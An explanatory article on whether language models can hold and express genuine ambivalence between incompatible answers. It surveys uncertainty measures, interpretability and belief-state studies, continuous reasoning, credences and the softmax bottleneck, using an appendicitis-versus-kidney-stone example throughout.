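# Can a language model represent genuine ambivalence between distinct answers?

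## What it means for a language model to be torn between answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats this until it has written a reply. For many questions the probabilities heavily favor one answer, but for others they are split between answers that cannot both be right. Ambivalence here means that two or more such answers each have substantial probability, while anything between them has little. This matters to anyone who acts on a model's reply, because another answer may have been almost as likely.

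*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right of the abdomen. A clinician might suspect acute appendicitis or a right-sided kidney stone and lack the information to choose. Doctors do confuse the two, because a stone low in the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, can hurt in the same place as an inflamed appendix. *Urological Causes Mimicking Acute Abdomen* (Ch, N and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 patients with such stones at an Indian surgical emergency department, where doctors at first suspected a general surgical condition instead in 10 of them. *Ureteral Stone Mimics Appendicitis* (Shavor, Pagenhardt and colleagues, 2020) describes a 17-year-old whose apparent appendicitis was an 11 mm stone. The diagnoses are not strictly exclusive, since a patient can have both at once, but *Concurrent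 acute appendicitis and obstructive ureterolithiasis* reports one such case with only eight known before it.

Suppose the symptoms fit both diagnoses about equally and someone asks a model what is wrong. It might reply in any of these ways:

- "This is acute appendicitis. The patient needs surgery."
- "A kidney stone has inflamed the appendix, and removing the appendix will let the stone pass."
- "Abdominal pain can have many causes, and it is hard to be certain."
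- "Appendicitis and a kidney stone are about equally likely, at roughly 48% each, with 4% for other causes. A urine test and a scan would help to tell them apart."

The confident diagnosis will be right about half the time, but a reader cannot distinguish it from a reply to which the model gave 99% probability. The reply that a stone has inflamed the appendix combines the two answers into a claim that neither supports. The reply that there are many possible causes is true of almost any patient and names neither candidate. Only the reply with weights shows the reader the split, and even that could be a habit of phrasing unconnected to the model's own probabilities.

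### From text to a drawn word

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a language model processes text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. It computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. It then predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, called the hidden state. A mechanism called attention lets this vector draw on all the earlier tokens, so after a description of the patient, the vector can reflect the fever and the site of the pain as well as the final word.

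Each token in the list also has a fixed vector of its own, learned in training. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state and the token's vector entry by entry, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is the token's logit. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service model with a two-number hidden state, (1.0, 0.5), and four possible tokens. The token for looking up an order has the vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens get 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

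p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. The four probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Since every logit depends on the same hidden state, the model may be unable to produce some combinations of probabilities, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

Under controlled conditions, the same network gives the same probabilities for the same text every time. Chance enters when the program picks a token. The program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. It adds that token to the text, and the computation starts again. A setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how much chance affects the choice. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 0.637 to 0.869, and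 a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. As temperature approaches zero, that probability approaches 1.

A token's probability is different from an answer's. Replies in favor of either diagnosis might begin with "The patient", so the first tokens would show no split. "Appendicitis" and "an inflamed appendix" begin with different tokens but mean the same thing. Ambivalence therefore depends on the answer distribution, which is the probability that the model would give each distinct answer, counting different wordings together. Researchers usually estimate it by collecting many complete replies and grouping them by meaning.

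Training sets all these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained their open model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on smaller batches that favored mathematics, code and long documents. The result is called a base model, which can suggest training on ordinary text alone, but the later batches for Olmo 3 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning.

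Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on example prompts with good responses. Preference training uses comparisons between responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score responses and then rewards high scores, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the chosen and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned scorer with a fixed rule that checks the answer. Post-training often concentrates the answer distribution on one answer, an effect called mode collapse.

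### Measuring a split

When a model splits its probability evenly between two diagnoses, it has nearly ruled out all the others and one good test might decide between the two, whereas an even spread over twenty diagnoses hardly narrows the possibilities.

The usual measure of spread is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, in bits. It easily separates an even split between two answers, which has an entropy of 1 bit, from a flat spread over twenty, which has 4.3, but it can fail badly in other cases. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, compare a 50/50 tie between two tokens with a distribution in which one token has probability 0.95 and the other 49,999 tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining 0.05. They describe the entropy as low in both cases, but it is slightly higher in the second, at 1.07 bits against 1 bit for the tie.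 Almost all of the 1.07 bits comes from the 49,999 unlikely tokens, because each is so improbable that it would be very surprising if it occurred.

The exponential of entropy (2^H when the entropy H is in bits) makes the problem easier to see. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains it as an effective number of types, meaning the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies it to tokens, so a value of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) groups claims by meaning and then applies it to the groups, which gives an effective number of answers.

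| Distribution | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Largest probability | Varentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers at 50% each | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One at 95%, 49,999 others sharing 5% | 1.07 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 18.7 |
| Four answers at 25% each | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two at 45% each, 100 others sharing 10% | 2.03 | 4.1 | 0.45 | 7.0 |

Effective number alone doesn't distinguish a near-certain model from an evenly divided one, or a model with two clear favorites from one with four, so a second measure is needed. Grünefeld and colleagues use p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token. This gives 0.25 for the evenly divided model and 0.0475 for the near-certain one. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) suggests varentropy, the variance of the surprise −log p around its average. Varentropy is zero whenever all options with nonzero probability are equally likely, so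 it has to be read together with entropy.

No such number measures whether the options differ in meaning. In Grünefeld and colleagues' example, the tie is between "the" and "a", and a model could give those two words equal probability even when every likely answer gives the same diagnosis. The safest practice is to group the answers by meaning and look at the few largest probabilities directly.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which answers hold the probability. An even split between appendicitis and a kidney stone has the same entropy as an even split between gallstones and a hernia. To compare two distributions answer by answer, researchers can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each answer. Suppose a model's replies divide 50/50 between appendicitis and a kidney stone, but when asked for probabilities it gives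 70% and 30%. Each difference is 0.2, so the distance is also 0.2, which is the share of probability that would have to move from one answer to the other to make the two distributions match. If the model gave 100% for appendicitis, the distance would be 0.5. The distance between the appendicitis–stone split and the gallstones–hernia split is 1, the maximum.

### Why a model may be split

The same 50/50 split can arise for quite different reasons, and what a good reply looks like depends on the reason.

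The patient's case involves missing knowledge. One diagnosis is correct, but the description lacks the facts that would identify it. A model can also lack the facts it needs, as with a precise question about an obscure event. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a system in this position decline to answer or consult an outside source.

An unclear question can leave a model torn between answers even when it knows everything relevant. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" The model may know every champion of that year but have no way to tell which sport the questioner had in mind. It could find out by asking the questioner, but more knowledge would not help.

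Some questions have several correct answers. Asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, a model may spread its probability over camels, lizards and scorpions without being in any doubt. These answers are incompatible only when the reply has room for just one. Puri and colleagues point out that a blood count and a urinalysis would both be appropriate tests for the abdominal patient, so the same model could be split over the diagnosis because it lacks information and over the next step because either test is fine.

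The remaining reason is disagreement among people. Informed people disagree about whether a city should ban cars from its center, and a clearer question or more facts may not bring them to agree. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variation in answers is desirable on a question like this, though it would be an error on a factual one, and that a model can supply it either by giving different views in different replies or by setting out several views in one. A weight of 40% on a political view is most naturally the share of people who hold it, rather than the chance that it is true, as it would be for a diagnosis.

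A single uncertainty score does not distinguish these reasons. Goloburda and colleagues rewrote 539 questions into three versions each, one with a unique answer, one with several acceptable answers and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scored each measure by how well it picked out bad replies, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. All 16 scored lower on questions with several acceptable answers than on questions with one. The score for semantic entropy, which is entropy computed after grouping replies by meaning, fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The score for the model's stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262.

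The spread of a model's answers can also mislead us about whether a question is ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues show that a model which knows only one meaning of a question may give the same answer whichever meaning is intended, which hides the ambiguity. For example, a model that knows only the American version of *The Office* could give the same date every time it is asked when the series ended. Rewordings with the same meaning also sometimes draw different answers, which suggests an ambiguity that is not there.

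### Three tests of ambivalence

Calling a person "torn" implies that they have beliefs and perhaps feel some discomfort. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider whether language models have degrees of belief, or credences. They think it is plausible but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that the usual experimental techniques may fail to track credences even if models have them. We can ask about ambivalence without settling this if we ask what a network computes, what it outputs over many runs, and what it can report.

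A model passes the internal test if its hidden state carries both answers and later computation uses them. The first condition is easy to meet. *Use and usability* (2026) describes the loosest sense of representation, in which any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it, as a heart rate represents excitement or anxiety. By that standard, almost any hidden state that follows a description of the patient represents both diagnoses, whatever the model goes on to write. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates information that a researcher can decode from information that the system uses. For instance, scientists can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorize it. Researchers usually test for use by intervening. If the model uses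 its information about a kidney stone, removing that information from the hidden state should lower the probability of "kidney stone" in the reply.

Harding proposed in 2023 that the definition of representation should include use, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the definition to a particular task makes it less general. This objection is weaker for ambivalence, because ambivalence is always about a particular question.

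The sampling test is simpler. Over many runs on the same question, both answers should appear in substantial shares. At temperature 1, an evenly split model should name each diagnosis in about 50 of 100 replies, give or take about 5 by chance. Near temperature zero, it may name the same diagnosis every time, so failing the test there reveals little about the underlying probabilities. A model can also pass when it is divided only across replies, because an early word drawn by chance can steer a whole reply toward one diagnosis and leave the model nearly certain by the end.

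To pass the reporting test, the model has to name both answers in a single reply, with weights close to those in its answer distribution. Researchers call this agreement faithfulness, as distinct from calibration, which is agreement between probabilities and how often the answers are correct. A reply can list answers with weights and still fall short. Puri and colleagues trained a model to list diagnoses with confidences, and they reproduce its reply about a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood. In its reasoning the model ranked tuberculosis first, pneumonia second and bronchitis third, but it then gave tuberculosis 0.40 and both pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30.

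## Whether the network holds several answers before it writes

If a reply names only appendicitis, the network may still have given some weight to a kidney stone before writing it. Language models process text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer adds to the vector at every position. The hidden state therefore has one version per layer, and only the last version goes to the output layer, which computes the logits. Researchers look for rival answers in the earlier versions.

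### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. To build one for the patient's case, a researcher could collect hidden states from thousands of case descriptions, label each with the probability of appendicitis that a panel of doctors would give, and choose weights that reproduce those probabilities. The probe succeeds if it also predicts the probabilities for descriptions that weren't used to choose the weights. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

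The logit lens, which needs no fitting, passes the hidden state from a middle layer through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers. If "appendicitis" and "kidney" both score highly at layer 20 but only "appendicitis" does at layer 32, the scores shifted toward the first diagnosis between those layers.

Both methods can find information that the model never uses. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, therefore pair probes with activation patching, which tests whether the model uses the information. In the patient's case, a researcher would run the model on two descriptions, one clearly fitting appendicitis and the other a kidney stone, then copy a hidden state from the second run into the first. If the reply changes to "kidney stone", the model used something in that state. Steering is similar, but it adds a chosen direction to the hidden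 state instead of replacing it.

A probe that finds an unchosen answer can also mislead about where the answer came from. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible sources. The network may encode general relations, such as which diseases cause fever and abdominal pain. It may have computed the consequences of each option for this particular case. Or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the second diagnosis from symptoms encoded in the vector, in which case the probe produces the answer rather than the network. More than one of these can be true at once, so without controls, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

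### Tracking a hidden variable

For most questions, nobody knows what probabilities a network ought to hold, so it is hard to grade a probe that tries to read them. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating text from a process they control. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. An ideal reader, who sees only the tokens, keeps a probability for every hidden state and updates it with Bayes' rule after each token. This distribution is called the belief state.

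Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid such a process in prose. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its internal vectors along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbors, so each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter network from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, without labels for the active direction.

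The ideal observer in this experiment is a calculation with full access to the ring's rules and to the writing model's token probabilities. Its belief in direction j after token x_t is

b_t(j) ∝ Σ_i b_{t−1}(i) · T_ij · P_j(x_t)

where T_ij is the chance of moving from direction i to direction j, and P_j(x_t) is the probability of the token when direction j is active. Suppose the observer is evenly split between two directions and the next word is twice as likely under one of them. Ignoring the small chance of a move, the split becomes two thirds to one third.

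A linear probe on the new network's hidden states matched the observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top guess was the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the observer and 12.5% for random guessing. A control network trained on unsteered text gave a low R². A more demanding control was trained on text with the same eight directions, but each switch was equally likely to go to any of the other seven. It reached 0.41, so most of the fit comes from recognizing the current direction in recent words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the ring. The gap disappears on text before the first switch, where knowing the ring would not help, which supports this explanation.

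This is modest evidence for ambivalence. After enough tokens in one direction, the observer is nearly certain, so part of the fit comes from positions where there was no split to represent. Jerpelea also did not intervene on the belief state, so it is unclear whether the network uses it.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) did intervene, using six existing open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed 30 of these 40 processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have been in the language models' training data. Late in each sequence, probes recovered the belief state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the positions, the fit almost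 vanished.

The probes may have detected only next-letter probabilities, which any good predictor must have. Different beliefs can give the same next-letter probabilities. Suppose state 1 of a process always emits F, state 2 always emits Q, and state 3 emits either with equal chance. A reader split evenly between states 1 and 2 expects F and Q at 50% each, and so does a reader certain of state 3, but only the first reader is ambivalent. In two of the four families of processes, Balcells and colleagues found that the network's hidden states predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did. In a third family the result varied, and in the fourth beliefs and next-letter probabilities carry the same information, so no linear probe could separate them.

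The researchers then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's predictions shifted toward those that fit the new belief, most reliably when the change was made in the last third of the layers. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is good evidence that an ordinary language model can hold a weighted split and use it, at least over the states of a letter generator. However, next-letter probabilities form part of the belief state, so that part alone could have caused the shift, and Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest influences later predictions. They also found that a lens fitted to intermediate layers usually predicted the letters better than the model's final output did, so some of what the network had computed never reached the output.

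### Rival answers to factual questions

Questions about facts come closer to the patient's case, though they offer no ideal observer for comparison. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tracked 2,256 such questions through the layers of four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The questions had 62 possible answers, which were countries, cities, languages or sports. At each layer, Rana averaged a model's hidden states over all the questions to which it gave the same answer, producing one average, or centroid, per answer. Rana then checked, on questions about new subjects, how often the hidden state was closest to the centroid of the answer the model went on to give.

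In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and later peaked at 94%. The other models showed the same jump within a single layer, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. To test whether the models use this representation, Rana took questions they had answered wrongly and shifted the hidden state by the vector from the wrong answer's centroid to the right answer's. This almost never worked before the jump, but late in the network it produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size.

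Rival answers show up in what Rana calls near misses, where a model answers an open question wrongly but picks the right option when the same question is multiple choice. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 by closeness to the hidden state. When the model gave other wrong answers, the median was between 4 and 8. This rank distinguished near misses from real gaps in knowledge about as well as the right answer's rank in the output probabilities did. The model's confidence in its own reply distinguished them less well, and in two of the four models it was close to chance. So the right answer was still visible in the output probabilities, even though the reply did not show it.

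A right answer ranked second might have had 45% of the probability or 5%, so ranks don't show how close the answers were in probability. Rana also always took the most likely token and set aside replies that hedged, refused or named two answers, where a split might have shown up in the text. These were up to 8.7% of replies for one model.

A model asked for a list has to keep several answers available. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Each layer in these networks has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the second of which works on one position at a time. Yan and Jia passed each part's contribution through the output layer to see which answers' scores it raised or lowered.

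Attention in the middle layers copied the subject, such as the country, to the last position. After that, the feed-forward parts raised the scores of all three answers that the model would give, regardless of which it had already written. So the network was raising the scores of the second and third cities before it wrote the first. From layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the scores of answers already written, and the feed-forward parts reinforced this. Yan and Jia confirmed that the country and the earlier answers both mattered by adding noise to either and then restoring selected parts of the computation. The probability of the next answer recovered by up to about 0.55.

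Several answers are clearly active at once here, but they compete only for a place in the list. Seattle and Los Angeles can both be American cities, whereas finding a stone would usually rule out appendicitis as the cause of the pain. Yan and Jia also analyzed only lists with three correct answers, which the models produced for about 70% of countries but fewer than 15% of artists and actors.

Some problems have several correct solutions, but the model writes only one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares how much information the hidden states before the answer carry about an unused correct path and about an incorrect decoy. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead had a higher ratio of the first to the second than one trained on the next token alone, and it was also more accurate. The comparison does not show whether the model used this information, so the unused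 path may not have influenced what it wrote.

### Several branches in one vector

Models often reason by writing out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought. Each token they write commits the text to one option. Continuous chain of thought avoids this by feeding a vector back into the network instead of a token. Coconut feeds back the last hidden state, while Soft Thinking feeds back a probability-weighted average of token vectors, e(p) = Σ p_i e_i, where p_i is the probability of token i and e_i is its vector.

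Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, show how one such vector can carry many branches of a search. The network receives a map of one-way links between points, a starting point r and two possible destinations, and it has to say which destination it can reach. After c steps, the continuous thought is

t_c = (1/√n) Σ e_v

where the sum runs over all n points v within c links of the start. At the next step, attention finds the links that begin at any point in the sum and adds the points where they end. The network thus explores every route at once, whereas a written chain of thought would have to choose a route and perhaps turn back.

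Zhu and colleagues also prove that training can produce this behavior in a simplified two-layer network. As training proceeds, the network follows links more and more strongly until that strength levels off. If it kept growing, points with many incoming links would crowd out the others, and the network could lose the correct route early.

Networks trained this way from the start do seem to use the branches. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a version of the task. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its intermediate vectors gave weight to both the correct next point and its rivals. But removing the continuous thoughts from fine-tuned existing models lowered their scores by at most one percentage point, because these models had learned to find the destination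 directly from the question and carry it along.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how QwQ-32B responds to mixed tokens without extra training. They compared its predictions after a mixed token with its predictions after each component alone, and the mixed token's predictions nearly always matched those of its most probable component. When they weighted two components 60/40, the logit lens showed both continuations becoming more probable in the first two or three layers, after which the continuation with the larger weight dominated and the other faded. On eight benchmarks, a DeepSeek model using Soft Thinking averaged 72.1%, close to the 71.6% it scored by always taking the top token and well below the 78.5% it scored with ordinary sampling.

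Part of the explanation is that Soft Thinking usually puts nearly all the weight on one token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats in the weights for QwQ-32B, about the same as a 96/4 split between two tokens. Where the weights were closer, many of the competing tokens were prepositions or punctuation marks rather than alternative lines of reasoning. But evenly weighted mixtures also collapsed in Pythia-1B, where predictions became sharply concentrated in the final layers. Predictions stayed spread out in a copy of the model with random parameters, and the collapse grew gradually during pretraining.

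In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) built vectors that were half one word and a quarter each of two others, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", and asked models what color the thing was. A faithful answer would have been 50% red, 25% green and 25% blue, but the models' average prediction was 99.5% red. Backour also scored how well hidden states preserved two-way mixtures, with 1 for exact preservation and 0 for a switch from one component to the other at the halfway point. The score was 0.632 in a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.130 in one with 27 billion. Untrained copies scored 0.818 and 0.611 respectively, so training accounts for much of the loss.

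These findings are compatible with the belief-state results. Ordinary text never contains a vector that is half "blood" and a quarter "grass", so pretraining doesn't train a model to treat one as a set of weights on different words. The models that Balcells and colleagues studied received ordinary tokens and computed the split from the evidence. A network may be able to form a split even if it can't interpret one supplied as a blended input.

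Feeding mixtures back creates a further problem, which would remain even if the network preserved each one perfectly. Let w be the weight on branch A, and let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even split and 1 for pure A. If both branches favor their own continuations equally strongly, Backour shows that each step replaces u with

tanh(Lu/2)

where L is the logarithm of the odds by which a branch favors its own continuation. The critical value is L = 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. With L = 4, a 52/48 split becomes 90/10 after five steps. With L = 1, splits of 70/30 and 30/70 both end up within one percentage point of 50/50 after five steps, so the record of which branch was ahead is nearly gone. In the two models that Backour measured, L was mostly above 2, which favors collapse onto one branch.

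Wu and colleagues got better results by adding random noise to the weights before forming each mixture, which let the reasoning leave the path of the most likely token. The noise makes it easier for separate runs to explore different branches, but the better results aren't evidence that a single run follows several at once.

### Whether a probability is a credence

Suppose a probe of a hidden state assigns about 50% each to appendicitis and a kidney stone, and 100 replies split the same way. Saying that the model has a credence of 0.5 in each diagnosis is a further claim. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and they argue that researchers usually mean such claims literally. Read this way, a credence is a real internal state that helps cause behavior, as it would be in a person. Economists, by contrast, commonly treat credences as only a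 compact way to describe an agent's choices.

Keeling and Street raise problems for each way of measuring a credence. A single stated confidence is one sample from a distribution of things the model might have said. Frequencies across many replies avoid this problem, but they depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature. They answer that temperature 1, with no unlikely tokens cut off, is a natural choice because it matches training. But they know of no account of why credences would reliably show up in the frequencies. Token probabilities have a further problem, because they apply to pieces of text and a credence applies to a claim.

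Probes do not settle the question either. Researchers have used hidden states to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true, but Keeling and Street point out that this could also work if the model had something like desires that happened to line up with the truth. Interventions help because they can show what a state does as well as what it correlates with.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single number from some of a model's outputs, treat it as a degree of belief, and test whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that these predictions generally improve with capability. This supports attributing credences to models in the economist's sense, as numbers that predict behavior. It gives less support to the claim that the network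 literally contains such a number, because many separate mechanisms could together produce the same behavior.

Another question is whether the model or a larger system would have the credence. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) separates the bare model, which maps a sequence of tokens to next-token probabilities, from the systems built around it. It ties belief to behavior, so the word "belief" fits a system better the more the system does. On that view, a bare model that gives a token 50% probability is a poor candidate for having a credence, and a medical assistant that orders a scan because two diagnoses are equally likely is a better one.

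Definitions of outright belief don't account for ties. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) counts a model as believing a claim if it gives the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. By that standard, a model evenly divided between the two diagnoses believes neither, even though it has nearly ruled out everything else. Credences can express the difference between those two diagnoses and the rest, which is a good reason to use them if models have them.

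*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for attributing beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. It also cites Freedman and Toni's finding that models' stated credences violate basic axioms of probability, which is a failure of coherence. For example, a model would violate them if it gave 70% to appendicitis and 60% to a stone while treating the two as mutually exclusive. The frequencies of a model's sampled answers always add up to 100%, but so do the frequencies of die rolls, so this kind of coherence is little evidence that the model has beliefs.

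The belief states in letter sequences do well on accuracy, and there is some evidence that the model uses them. Uniformity, which requires a representation to work the same way across subjects, is harder to show. Rana's centroids come closest, because a country's centroid built from questions about people's citizenship also identified that country in questions about towns and films. But a centroid identifies the model's answer without showing how much weight the model gives it. The case for a credence would be much stronger if researchers found a weight for appendicitis that stayed the same across questions about the diagnosis, the next test and the need for surgery, and if changing that weight changed all three replies.

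## What the output layer can and cannot express

A hidden state may represent both diagnoses, but that helps a reader only if the output layer can give both of them substantial probability. This layer computes the logits using token vectors that stay the same for every text, so only the hidden state can vary. A typical model therefore has to set tens of thousands of logits with the few thousand numbers in its hidden state. (The calculations here leave out the constant that some models, though not GPT-2, add to each logit.)

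### Many logits from one vector

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator, which makes the consequences easy to calculate. The log odds between tokens i and j are

log(p_i / p_j) = h · (w_i − w_j)

where h is the hidden state, w_i is the vector of token i, and the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first number sets the odds of B against A, and the second sets the odds of C against A. The network can't set the odds of D against A separately, because they always equal the product of the other two. If B is three times as likely as A and C is twice as likely as A, D must be six times as likely as A.

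*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general argument. A language can be described by a table with one row for every possible context and one column for every token, where each entry is the log of the token's probability in that context. A model's version of the table is the matrix of hidden states times the matrix of token vectors, minus a constant in each row for the softmax denominator. If the hidden state has d numbers, the product has rank at most d, which means that all its rows can be built by scaling and adding just d of them. The row constants raise the limit to d + 1. So if the true table has a rank higher than d + 1, the model gets at least one context wrong, however powerful the rest of the network is.

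Nobody has the true table, so Yang and colleagues could only offer reasons to think its rank is high. If it were low, a few hundred basic patterns could generate the probabilities for every context, and they knew of no such patterns in linguistics. Hidden states at the time had hundreds of entries, and vocabularies had up to about 100,000 words.

This argument proves that the output layer must make an error somewhere, but not where. The error could be a failure to split evenly between two diagnoses, or it could be ranking two absurd words in slightly the wrong order, which no reader would notice. To find out whether the layer can block a two-way split, we have to look at particular words.

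### King, woman, queen and man

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, consider a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow first to the woman or the king, and then "decided on the". The next word should be "woman" or "king", with about equal probability. But contexts that favor "queen" over "king" tend to favor "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, so training gives the four words vectors that roughly form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners:

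w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man

If this holds exactly, the logits of "king" and "woman" add up to the same total as the logits of "queen" and "man", whatever the hidden state is. Taking exponentials and dividing both sides by the square of the softmax denominator gives

p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

Suppose "king" and "woman" each have probability p. The probabilities of "queen" and "man" then have to multiply to p², and two positive numbers with that product add up to at least 2p. The four probabilities therefore add up to at least 4p, so p can't exceed 25%. A model with these vectors can be confident in one word, with 98% on "king", 1% each on "queen" and "man", and 0.01% on "woman". It can also split evenly between "king" and "queen", which are neighboring corners. But it can't split evenly between "king" and "woman" without giving the other two words at least as much probability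 in total.

A word whose vector lies between those of two others also limits how a model can divide probability between them. Suppose the vector for "maybe" were exactly halfway between those for "yes" and "no". The probability of "maybe" would then be the square root of p(yes) · p(no), so in an even split all three words would be equally likely and none could exceed a third. The model would produce "maybe", a blend of the two answers in a single token, as often as either definite answer. Chang and McCallum prove more generally that if a set of word vectors is linearly dependent and lies on one side of a plane through the origin, then the set contains a group of words whose logits no hidden state can make all positive and higher than those of the rest.

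Real vectors form parallelograms only approximately. Write ε for the deviation, w_king + w_woman − w_queen − w_man. The equation becomes

p(king) · p(woman) = exp(h · ε) · p(queen) · p(man)

so the number h · ε determines how far a model can escape the limit. A split with 45% each for "king" and "woman" and 5% each for "queen" and "man" needs exp(h · ε) to be 0.45² / 0.05² = 81, which makes h · ε equal to ln 81, or about 4.4. In general, the largest equal share is 1 / (2 + 2 exp(−h · ε / 2)).

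| h · ε | Largest equal share for "king" and "woman" | Share left for "queen" and "man" each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.2 | 26.2% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 13.4% |
| 4.4 | 45.0% | 5.0% |
| 9.2 | 49.5% | 0.5% |

Chang and McCallum illustrate their theorem by assuming a deviation shorter than 0.01 and a hidden state no longer than 20, which keeps h · ε below 0.2. With those lengths, the approximate parallelogram is almost as restrictive as the exact one. But with a hidden state of length 20, a deviation of 0.22 in the right direction would be enough for the 45/45 split.

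Their measurements on real models do not settle which is closer to the truth. In three GPT models and two T5 models, they estimated how far sets of related words were from exact linear dependence, and divided the result by the same estimate for random words. Related words were closer to dependence than random words, and larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. But this ratio does not measure the size of h · ε, which determines the split.

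### Several vectors in place of one

One way around the limit is to use more than one vector per prediction. Yang and colleagues proposed a mixture of softmaxes, which derives K vectors from the hidden state, computes a full distribution from each, and averages the distributions:

p(x) = Σ_k π_k · p_k(x)

Here p_k is the distribution from vector k, and π_k is its weight. If one vector puts all the probability on "king" and another puts it all on "woman", equal weights give 50% to each and nothing to "queen". The averaging has to come after the softmax, because averaging the vectors first produces a single vector with the same limits as before.

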